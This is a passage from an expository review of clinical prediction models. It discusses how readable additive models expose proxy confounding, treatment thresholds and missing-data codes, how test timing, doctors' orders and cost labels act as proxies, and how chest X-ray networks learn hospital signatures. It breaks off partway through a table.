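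Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten datasets, six of them medical. EBMs without pair terms had an average AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that could use interactions, and random forests averaged 0.855. But on MIMIC-II, a database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the random forest reached 0.860 and the EBM only 0.834. Any loss in AUC from using a readable model therefore has to be measured for each task.

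More recent comparisons are mixed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that GAMs predicted about as accurately as neural networks and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. EBMs did worse in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark with 51 datasets from many fields. It ranks models by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. In one set of results, tuned EBMs were rated 1292, compared with 1446 for XGBoost and 1569 for a neural network called RealMLP. On these ratings, an EBM should beat XGBoost on about 29% of datasets and RealMLP on about 17%.

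Elo ratings ignore the size of a win, so a model that always loses by a thousandth of a point of AUC still gets a low rating. The benchmark also covers only tasks for which a random split of the data is appropriate. A model that exploits a proxy scores better on such a split (see the first section), so part of a black-box model's lead in a clinical task could come from proxies that a hospital would not want it to use.

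### Shapes that point to a hidden variable

Proxy confounding is easiest to recognise when an effect is in the wrong direction, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that in those data a history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%.

A curve can also start in the expected direction and then reverse. The readmission model assigns a higher risk to patients with a few recent outpatient visits, but a lower risk to those with 100 to 200 visits in the past year. Many of these frequent visitors are dialysis patients who come to the hospital once or twice a week, so the visit count is a proxy for the regular care they already receive from staff.

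Treatment thresholds produce sharper shapes. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is five percentage points per unit of a blood measurement, and treatment brings anyone's risk to 12%. Doctors might follow a strict rule, treating everyone at a level of 4 or above and nobody below it, or a loose rule, treating a larger share of patients as the level rises.

| Level | Risk if untreated | Recorded risk, strict rule | Share treated, loose rule | Recorded risk, loose rule |
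|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 10% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 90% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 100% | 12% |

Under the strict rule, the recorded risk climbs to almost 20% just below a level of 4 and then drops to 12%. This 8-point drop is the benefit of treatment for a patient at the threshold. Under the loose rule, the drop becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues found both shapes in simulations that combined four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold.

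Lengerich and colleagues treat a jump or hump as a possible sign that doctors intervene too late, as well as a warning about the model. In the example, untreated risk passes 12% at a level of 2.4, so the doctors would save lives by starting treatment at that level.

Curves fitted to real patient data have similar features. In MIMIC-II, Chang and colleagues found dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which they describe as thresholds at which physicians treat more aggressively. In the pneumonia data, risk rises abruptly when systolic pressure is below 80.

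A jump at a round or socially important number may have a cause other than a treatment rule. The pneumonia model's age curve has a small jump at 67, where the error bars are fairly tight. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at about 65 may have changed people's activity, health insurance and willingness to seek care early. They also list more ordinary explanations, including overfitting and correlations with other variables, and readers cannot tell from the curve which explanation is correct.

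Finally, some strange shapes come from codes for missing data. Most pneumonia patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, because the database used 0 for "not measured or assumed normal". The curve is low at 0, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem well. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a value of 0, and nobody has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve looks flat across this range only because there is no data there. If another hospital entered a patient's actual heart rate and it was normal, the model would have no training data for patients with similar recorded values.

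A missing-data code can also fall in the middle of a normal range. In MIMIC-II, the curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood drops sharply at exactly 332. Staff usually did not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the population average, 332. A histogram below the curve helps identify such cases because it shows that a large share of patients have exactly the same value.

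### Two tests for discontinuous and paradoxical risk

A person can easily overlook a small jump among dozens of graphs, so Lengerich and colleagues developed two tests that start from an EBM's staircase curves. One looks for discontinuities, or sudden jumps. The other looks for what they call paradoxical risk, in which effective treatment leaves sicker patients with a lower recorded risk than healthier, untreated ones.

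Let $t_j$ be the threshold between two steps of a curve $f$, and let $y_j$ be the curve's value there. The first test replaces the steps around $t_j$ with a straight line:

$$\tilde f(x) = y_{j-1} + \frac{x - t_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}\,(y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}) \quad \text{for } t_{j-1} \le x < t_{j+1}$$

Elsewhere, $\tilde f$ is the same as $f$. The test statistic compares how probable the patients' actual outcomes are under each version:

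$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

A large positive $T$ favours a jump over a gradual change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients just below a threshold die, and 100 of 1,000 just above it. The stepped curve predicts risks of 20% and 10%. The straight line passes through the midpoint in log odds, so it predicts 14.3% for both groups. $T$ is then about 20, so the observed deaths are almost 700 million times as probable under the stepped curve as under the straight line. With the same death rates but only 50 patients on each side, $T$ is about 1 and the deaths are only 2.8 times as probable under the stepped curve, which is weak evidence.

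The paper then rewrites $T$ as a sum of the gaps between the curves, each signed by the patient's outcome. This is not exact for a logistic model, because the sum leaves out each patient's predicted risk, so the first definition of $T$ is the sound one. If deaths count as +1 and survivals as −1, the sum in this example is 81 instead of 20.

The second test looks for a change of direction. It calculates the slope of the curve around each threshold,

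$$s_j = \frac{y_{j+1} - y_{j-1}}{t_{j+1} - t_{j-1}}$$

and keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. A changepoint method, which finds the places where a sequence shifts from one pattern to another, then locates the thresholds at which the sign switches. Lengerich and colleagues restrict the search to peaks. Valleys are common in healthy biology, since a blood measurement can be too low or too high. A peak means that risk falls as the measurement gets further from normal, which is harder to explain without treatment. For both tests, resampling the patients gives confidence intervals.

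The researchers applied the method to the 1987–88 pneumonia data and to three versions of MIMIC, which contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations that included intensive care. The MIMIC versions cover successive periods at one hospital system, so they also show how the curves changed as care changed.

| Input | Shape of the risk curve in MIMIC | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | In the newest version, highest at 3–5 mg/dL and lower above that | Fall at high levels became stronger |
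| Sodium | Falls above 150 mEq/L; risk above 155 is lower than at 145 | Present in all three versions |
| Blood urea nitrogen | In the oldest version, steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat to 100 | Rise became much smaller |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remained clear |

The main example is creatinine, which the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level indicates that they are failing. APACHE II, a widely used severity score for intensive care, assigns more risk as creatinine rises, but in the newest MIMIC data the risk peaks at about 3.5 mg/dL, which is one of the score's thresholds. The pneumonia data contain a similar peak and a valley at the healthy level of about 1 mg/dL.

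The newest MIMIC version also records treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could check their explanation. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. The fall in risk at high sodium levels also coincides with more water and electrolyte replacement. The researchers suggest that more patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the care the sickest patients receive.

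This is better evidence than the doctors' recollections in the asthma case, because the data show that treatment changes roughly where expected. But it does not prove that dialysis lowers the risk. A patient with very high creatinine may have been on dialysis for years and entered intensive care for another reason, while a patient with a level of 4 may have kidneys that just failed during a severe infection. If such differences explain the peak, earlier dialysis might not help the second patient. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish the causal link.

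### Equally accurate models with different curves

Reading a curve is useful only if the curve reflects the data and not an arbitrary choice by the fitting algorithm. Correlated inputs make such choices unavoidable. If two inputs are identical, the model can attribute their whole effect to either one or split it between them in any proportion without changing its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate a less extreme case with simulated data. The data have seven inputs, but only the first, fifth and sixth directly affect the outcome. The fifth is the square of the third plus a little noise. A model with the three correct inputs had a typical prediction error of 0.528. Replacing the fifth input with the third raised the error only to 0.539, a difference about the size of the variation between repeated runs. A reader of the second model would see a clear curve for the third input, even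 though it has no direct effect on the outcome.

Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine both rise when the kidneys fail. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and refitting the model can change the graphs of the other inputs. A strange creatinine curve might therefore partly compensate for the blood urea nitrogen curve, so a reader has to check correlated inputs together.

Choosing the simplest model can make the problem worse. In a dataset of criminal defendants, Chang and colleagues found that race had almost no effect on predicted reoffending in a greedy tree model but a strong effect in a spline model of similar accuracy. The greedy model may have absorbed the effect of race through other inputs. A clinical model could hide the effect of a rare disease in the same way. Some researchers penalize correlated curves, but if two inputs are identical, a model trained with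 this penalty uses one of them at random. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

The type of function matters too. Chang and colleagues fitted splines to the oxygen measurement with the artificial value at 332. The splines could not follow the sharp drop, so the curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and understated the risk for patients in that range. The splines also smoothed away the dips in blood-pressure risk. Yet their average AUC on the pneumonia data was 0.852, compared with 0.853 for the EBM, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to reject them.

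Trees have the opposite weakness and can add jumps to a smooth curve. To test how well each method recovers a known curve, Chang and colleagues kept the real MIMIC-II inputs but generated new outcomes from models they had already fitted. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. These are two of the three places where the researchers had inferred treatment thresholds from the real data. The thresholds may still be real, but a tree-based curve is weaker evidence for them than it appears. This also affects the discontinuity test of Lengerich and colleagues, which starts from tree-based curves. If the test uses the same patients as the fitting, the stepped version has an advantage over the straight line, because the algorithm fitted the steps to those patients.

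No method was best on every measure. Chang and colleagues scored how closely each method recovered the known curves in its worst case, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. On average, a method that fits flat stretches with occasional jumps scored 53.8, a tree-based GAM built with XGBoost 52.2, the EBM 38.1 and splines 35.1. A jump that appears in the EBM, the XGBoost GAM and the flat-stretch method deserves more trust than one that appears only in the EBM.

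Neural additive models, introduced in 2021, replace each tree-based function with a small neural network and train all the networks together. Van Ness and colleagues report that most of these models learn curves that are too smooth, so they can miss thresholds, as splines can. DNAMite, their version, divides each input into bins and learns a separate representation for each bin. It then blends neighbouring bins by an amount the developer can adjust. Missing values get their own bin, which prevents the confusion caused by a blood urea nitrogen of 0. Neural networks do not solve the problem of correlated inputs, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks' extra flexibility makes it worse.

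### A readmission model with more than 4,000 terms

The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues is a test of whether a model with thousands of terms can still be read. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013, about 9% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. The model had 3,956 inputs, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier hospital stays, and pair terms brought the total to 4,456 terms.

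Nobody can carefully examine that many graphs, which would take more than 74 hours at one minute each. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's risk. Their first example is a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93.3%. The four largest contributions come from the number of inpatient visits: 40 in total, including 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The next two come from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

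These six terms add about 1.49 to the patient's score. Raising the risk from the average of 8.9% to this patient's 93.3% takes about 4.95, so the six terms account for only 30% of the difference. A doctor would have to read many more to understand why the prediction is so high. The researchers estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient, which is far below 4,456 but still a lot to read on a ward round.

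The second patient has a 92.6% predicted risk of readmission. The top six inputs are all drugs, including several for cancer and others that suppress the immune system or relieve nausea from chemotherapy. Together they multiply the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues infer that the patient has a cancer that is not responding well to aggressive treatment. The model has learned only that high doses of these drugs are associated with readmission, but a reader who took the terms as causal might conclude that stopping chemotherapy would keep the patient out of hospital.

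Sorting the terms by patient also makes systematic errors harder to find. A doctor who sees only the six terms that raise a patient's risk the most will not see a term that wrongly lowers it, such as asthma in the pneumonia model. The developers need a second list of the terms that lower it the most.

Ranking terms by importance across the whole model can also miss a misleading term. Caruana and colleagues mention three measures of importance: the loss of AUC from removing the term, the term's accuracy on its own, and its largest contribution for any patient. A misleading term for a rare disease has little effect on overall AUC, so a reader is most likely to notice it using the third measure.

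### Plausible curves can still be confounded

Readers investigate curves that surprise them, but a curve still looks reasonable if a hidden variable changes only the size of an effect. In the invented hospital from the first section, a condition raised the risk of death by 5 percentage points and an unrecorded treatment lowered it by 10. If doctors treated 50% of the patients with the condition and 10% of the others, the fitted effect would be 5 + (−10 × 0.4) = +1 percentage point. The direction agrees with medical knowledge, but the effect is a fifth of its true size.

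The effect of good treatment can be even harder to detect. Suppose the doctors in the threshold example start treatment at exactly 2.4. The recorded risk rises to 12% and then stays flat, so there is no jump or peak for either test to find. A patient at a level of 6 appears to be at no higher risk than one at 2.4, although without treatment the first patient's risk would be 30%. The two tests are therefore better at finding badly placed thresholds than at finding hidden treatment in general. If a hospital used the flat curve to decide who could go without treatment, patients at the highest levels would face the largest increase in risk.

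Readers may also be less likely to question a result they expected. In the pneumonia model, cancer significantly raises the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the disease, its treatment and the frailty of patients in its final stages, which makes medical sense. But doctors may also have given less aggressive care to some patients with terminal cancer, perhaps at the patients' own request, and the inputs do not record this. Part of the increase could reflect those decisions, and the curve would look the same whether or not it did.

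## Test orders, codes, notes and costs as proxies

The asthma term and the creatinine peak reflected treatments that were missing from the models' inputs. Many other proxies are in the inputs themselves, because a test order, a billing code or a note also reflects what clinicians already believe about the patient.

### The timing of a test compared with its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much of this information laboratory test orders contain. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. They examined how well each of 272 common tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years after that year ended.

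In the first experiment, a logistic regression received only a patient's age, sex and race, and whether the patient had had a given test. Having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests, they were more likely to survive. Doctors at these hospitals typically order such tests at routine check-ups.

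The second experiment used one randomly chosen result per patient for each test. Some additive models used the result (its value and any "high" or "low" flag from the laboratory), and others used the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind). The researchers could fit models with two consecutive tests for 210 of the test types. For 174 of these, the result or the timing improved predictions of survival over age, sex and race alone, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the 174 (68%). For 127 tests, a model with both did better than a model with either one.

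Part of timing's advantage may come from having more variables. When Agniel and colleagues compared single variables, the interval between tests was the best predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, the result's value for 56 and the hour for 47.

The white blood cell count, which doctors use to look for infection among other things, shows how strong the effect can be:

| Normal result | Alive after three years | Abnormal result | Alive after three years |
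|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% if low, 91.4% if high |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% if low, 88.8% if high |
| Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% if low, 95.3% if high |

Agniel and colleagues explain the first row by noting that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Hospital routine is another explanation. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later. A 4 am test may therefore mean only that the patient was staying in hospital. Adjusting for the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival in the Boston data.

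The review also describes a case in which researchers attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff took samples more often from sicker patients.

The number of entries in a patient's record is a proxy for illness. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore selects for sicker ones.

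Reading a risk curve would not have exposed the timing effect. A curve for the white cell count rises at both extremes, as a doctor would expect, whether or not the hour of the test matters more than the count. Agniel and colleagues found the effect by fitting separate models to the results and to the timing. They deliberately kept these models simple, with one type of test in each. The hour would probably add less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses and other test results.

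### Who can use a doctor's suspicion

Agniel and colleagues argue against discarding the timing of tests as noise. A test at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, which hospital databases often do not record in any other usable form. An insurer can use this information to forecast costs. A researcher whose data lack test results could use how soon doctors repeated each test to guess which results were abnormal.

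A prediction based on test orders is much less useful to the doctor who ordered the test. If a model raises a patient's risk because the doctor ordered a blood culture, the higher score reflects a suspicion she already had. A colleague covering several wards might still learn something from it. Neither doctor can treat the timing of a test as a cause, since delaying a blood test would not help anyone survive.

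The signal also depends on each hospital's routines. If a hospital moved its routine blood draw from 4 am to 6 am, a test at either hour would mean something different, even though the patients were the same. Agniel and colleagues warn that even a fuller model of this kind might be useful only at the two hospitals where they worked.

### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment begins

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment improves survival, so an alert is most useful before a doctor has recognised the condition. Developers usually evaluate sepsis models on predictions made before the patient meets the formal criteria, but doctors often start tests and treatment before that point.

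In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals used. The model is a logistic regression that updates each patient's score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, and 3,766 of them (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

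The researchers took the model's highest score before a cut-off point in each stay, and then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Predictions included | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, about 5% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage was no more informative than picking a patient at random. Blood cultures, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis, made the most difference. The AUC was 0.53 when predictions were cut off before the culture order, compared with 0.61 when they were cut off before fluids.

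Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The fall in AUC does not prove this, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first of the four orders, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

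To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The drops are 0.09 and 0.15, so as a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's loss would have occurred without any reliance on orders.

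The scoring method may account for some of the loss in both models. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours. A patient who never had sepsis or any of the four orders could be scored until discharge, which allowed many more chances for a high maximum score. This could help explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. The extra 0.06 that the Epic model lost is therefore better evidence that it relied on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis than the AUC of 0.47 is.

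An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The model could both repeat one doctor's suspicion and help patients, because its alert might get the rest of the team to act sooner. A retrospective study of scores cannot measure that effect.

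The researchers exposed this problem by changing the time at which they judged the predictions. Anyone with time-stamped scores and orders can do the same, even for a proprietary model whose terms they cannot inspect.

### Coma scores for patients whom nobody could assess

A measurement can also become a proxy for the way staff fill in a form. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. Staff cannot score a heavily sedated patient accurately and should record that medication made scoring impossible. But guidance is unclear, and some enter a 3 and others a 15. These entries resemble the zeros for unmeasured values in the pneumonia data, but they are harder to spot because 3 is also a genuine score.

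van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, examined models that hospitals use to compare intensive care units. These models predict how many of a unit's patients should die, and managers compare the prediction with the actual deaths. A unit that enters 3 for sedated patients gets inflated predictions, so it appears to save more lives than it does.

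The researchers grouped the units by how often each unit recorded a 3, then calculated each group's false-positive rate, the share of surviving patients whom the model had placed above a 5% risk of death. They compared an older model with an additive model they had designed to be more robust to such recording habits.

| How often the unit recorded a 3 | False-positive rate, older model | False-positive rate, additive model |
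|---|---|---|
| Most often (top 5% of units) | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| Middle 90% | 27.7% | 16.7% |
| Least often (bottom 5%) | 15.4% | 9.8% |

van Schaik and colleagues conclude that the additive model is more robust because the rate in the first row halved. But it also fell by 40% in the middle group and by 36% in the last, so much of the improvement had nothing to do with recording habits. Units that often record a 3 may also simply have sicker patients. A well-calibrated model would place more of their survivors above the 5% line too. Comparing predicted with actual deaths in each group would have been a more direct test.

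The researchers found the pattern by comparing error rates between groups of units, treating both models as black boxes. Reading the additive model's curve for the coma scale would probably not have revealed it. The curve should be high at 3 anyway, because patients in a true coma often die. If sedated patients die less often, including them makes the estimated risk at 3 too high for them and too low for patients in a coma, but the curve keeps its expected shape.

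### Billing codes and discharge notes

Inspecting the largest weights was enough to reveal the leak in Ramadan and colleagues' billing-code models. Using only codes from earlier visits would prevent that leak, but those codes still reflect how patients use care and how hospitals bill for it.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These are not relevant to stroke but identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. Anyone who knows medicine could find this problem by reading the list of predictors.

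Selecting patients by a code can also distort a study. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of comparing albumin with crystalloids, which are cheaper resuscitation fluids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. A researcher who selects patients by this code would compare albumin patients with an unusually sick crystalloid group and overestimate albumin's benefit.

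Clinical notes raise the same problem. On the day of an operation, a surgeon may write "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model that predicts next-day discharge from the notes can then rely on the plan without learning anything about recovery. Filtering the notes by date does not remove the sentence, because the surgeon wrote it before the patient left.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, tried to find and remove such phrases. Their data covered 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one hospital, 438 of which ended the day after the operation. The audit had four steps:

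1. Train BioClinicalBERT, a language model already adapted to clinical text, to predict next-day discharge from the notes.
2. Use SHAP, an attribution method that divides each prediction among the words of the note, to find the words with the most influence in the training data.
3. Mask the influential words that also appear on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
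4. Retrain the same model on the masked notes and test it on unmasked ones.

SHAP showed that the original model relied heavily on "discharge", "dc" and phrases about imminent release. After the audit, these words had much less influence. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the share of next-day discharges that the model identified fell from 68% to 57%. The share of its discharge predictions that were correct rose from 61% to 66%. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, improved from 0.093 to 0.071.

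The masking clearly changed the model, but it is less certain why. Cho and colleagues did not retrain a model with randomly chosen words masked, so they cannot rule out that masking any words would have made the predictions more cautious. They also give no confidence intervals. If the test set contained a fifth of the patients, the lost 11 percentage points would be about ten people.

The audit also leaves some clues in the text. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" becomes "Likely home [MASK] if pain controlled", which still reveals the plan. The researchers accept that a language model can infer a masked word from its context. The procedure masks only words on a prepared list. SHAP could confirm the researchers' suspicion about discharge words, but the audit could not discover and remove a proxy that nobody had thought to list.

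The choice of notes may create another leak. For patients who stayed longer, the paper describes excluding notes from the day before discharge onwards. Taken literally, this would admit notes from the second or third day after surgery, which patients who left on the first day could not have. Elsewhere the paper describes all the inputs as notes from the day of surgery, which would avoid the problem.

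Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a surgeon's plan can be a legitimate input. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow should want the model to use the plan, so the audit removed information useful to that manager. A surgeon deciding whether a patient is ready to leave needs a prediction based on pain, mobility and other signs of recovery. The hospital may not need the notes for either purpose, since boosted trees using only coded data, such as procedures and demographics, reached an AUC of 0.95.

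### Cost as a stand-in for need

The proxies in the examples above are inputs, but a label can also be a proxy. A model can then predict the label accurately and still mislead the people who use it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The programmes were meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted health care costs. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

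The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

The gap arises because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. On average, the Black patients in the study had 1.90 active chronic illnesses and cost $8,442 a year, compared with 1.20 illnesses and $7,540 for white patients. That is about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, though the comparison is crude because some illnesses cost more than others. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, which fits the researchers' explanation of unequal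 access to care.

Suppose each illness leads to $6,000 of care in one group of patients and $4,000 in another, and a programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $24,000. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, while those in the second need six. This can happen even if group membership is not an input to the model, because last year's bills already reflect the difference. If the programme ranked patients by number of illnesses instead, a patient with five would always come before a patient with four.

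Reading this model's terms would not reveal the problem. Higher past spending does predict higher future spending, and each curve could be exactly right for the label. Adding more inputs would only improve the prediction of costs. The two groups' average scores were also similar, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by taking Black and white patients with the same score and comparing their actual health, which the algorithm did not predict.

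"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the effect on the programme with a simulation. Starting at the 97th-percentile cutoff, the simulation repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

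This figure comes from a simulation that used the patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm has in advance, so an algorithm retrained with a better label would probably close less of the gap. The researchers also tried alternative algorithms and, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, judged each one by how far it reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score.

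A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because people with poor access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap may be larger than 26%. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, and found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients at the same score. Even a perfect measure of illness would not by itself show which patients the programme helps most. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but checking this requires a prediction under intervention.

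Sepsis models have a milder version of the problem, because experts still disagree about how to define sepsis. In a later study of a locally trained model, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the model's accuracy and how early it gave warning varied considerably with the definition. If a hospital compares two sepsis models by their published AUCs, the difference may therefore come from how each study defined sepsis.

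## Scanners, hospitals and linked biomarkers in medical images

A reader can go through the inputs of a model built on medical records and ask what each one might stand for. This doesn't work for images, because a single pixel means little by itself. A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels gives a neural network 50,176 brightness values, which together reflect the lungs, but also the scanner, the patient's position and any tubes in the chest. The network can learn any of these patterns if it helps to predict the label.

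The unwanted patterns fall roughly into three groups:

| Kind of trace | Examples | What it can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Visible artefacts | Laterality markers (metal tokens that show left or right), printed text, arrows | The hospital, department or dataset |
| Invisible acquisition differences | Sharpness, contrast, file compression, tissue staining | The scanner, laboratory or dataset |
| Traces of care | Chest drains, portable scanners, rulers beside skin lesions | A diagnosis or suspicion that a doctor already had |

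Pathologists stain tissue on microscope slides with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and the shades vary between laboratories. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022), a review, cites work in which neural networks predicted which centre had supplied a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data.

### A pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital

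*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120 images, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396 and Indiana University's network 3,807. Of these, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

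The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. These were the AUCs:

| Training images | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Both networks trained on images from a single hospital did clearly worse at the other training hospital. Their smaller drops in performance at Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

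The joint network's AUC of 0.931 in the table overstates how well it detects pneumonia within either hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the single-hospital networks. The joint score is higher because AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it, and in nearly three-quarters of those pairs in the joint test set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which ignored the X-rays, and its AUC was 0.861.

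The joint network also had the highest AUC of the three at Indiana, so pooling the hospitals' data did no visible harm there. Its AUC was still lower than the 0.931 a hospital might have expected.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the pixels. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the laterality markers, but these were not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that subtle differences in image processing or compression could be responsible.

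Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a network could use the scanner as a proxy for pneumonia.

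A network can recognise a hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia. The best evidence that the network used it comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital across five datasets. Each dataset contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of its patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
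|---|---|---|---|
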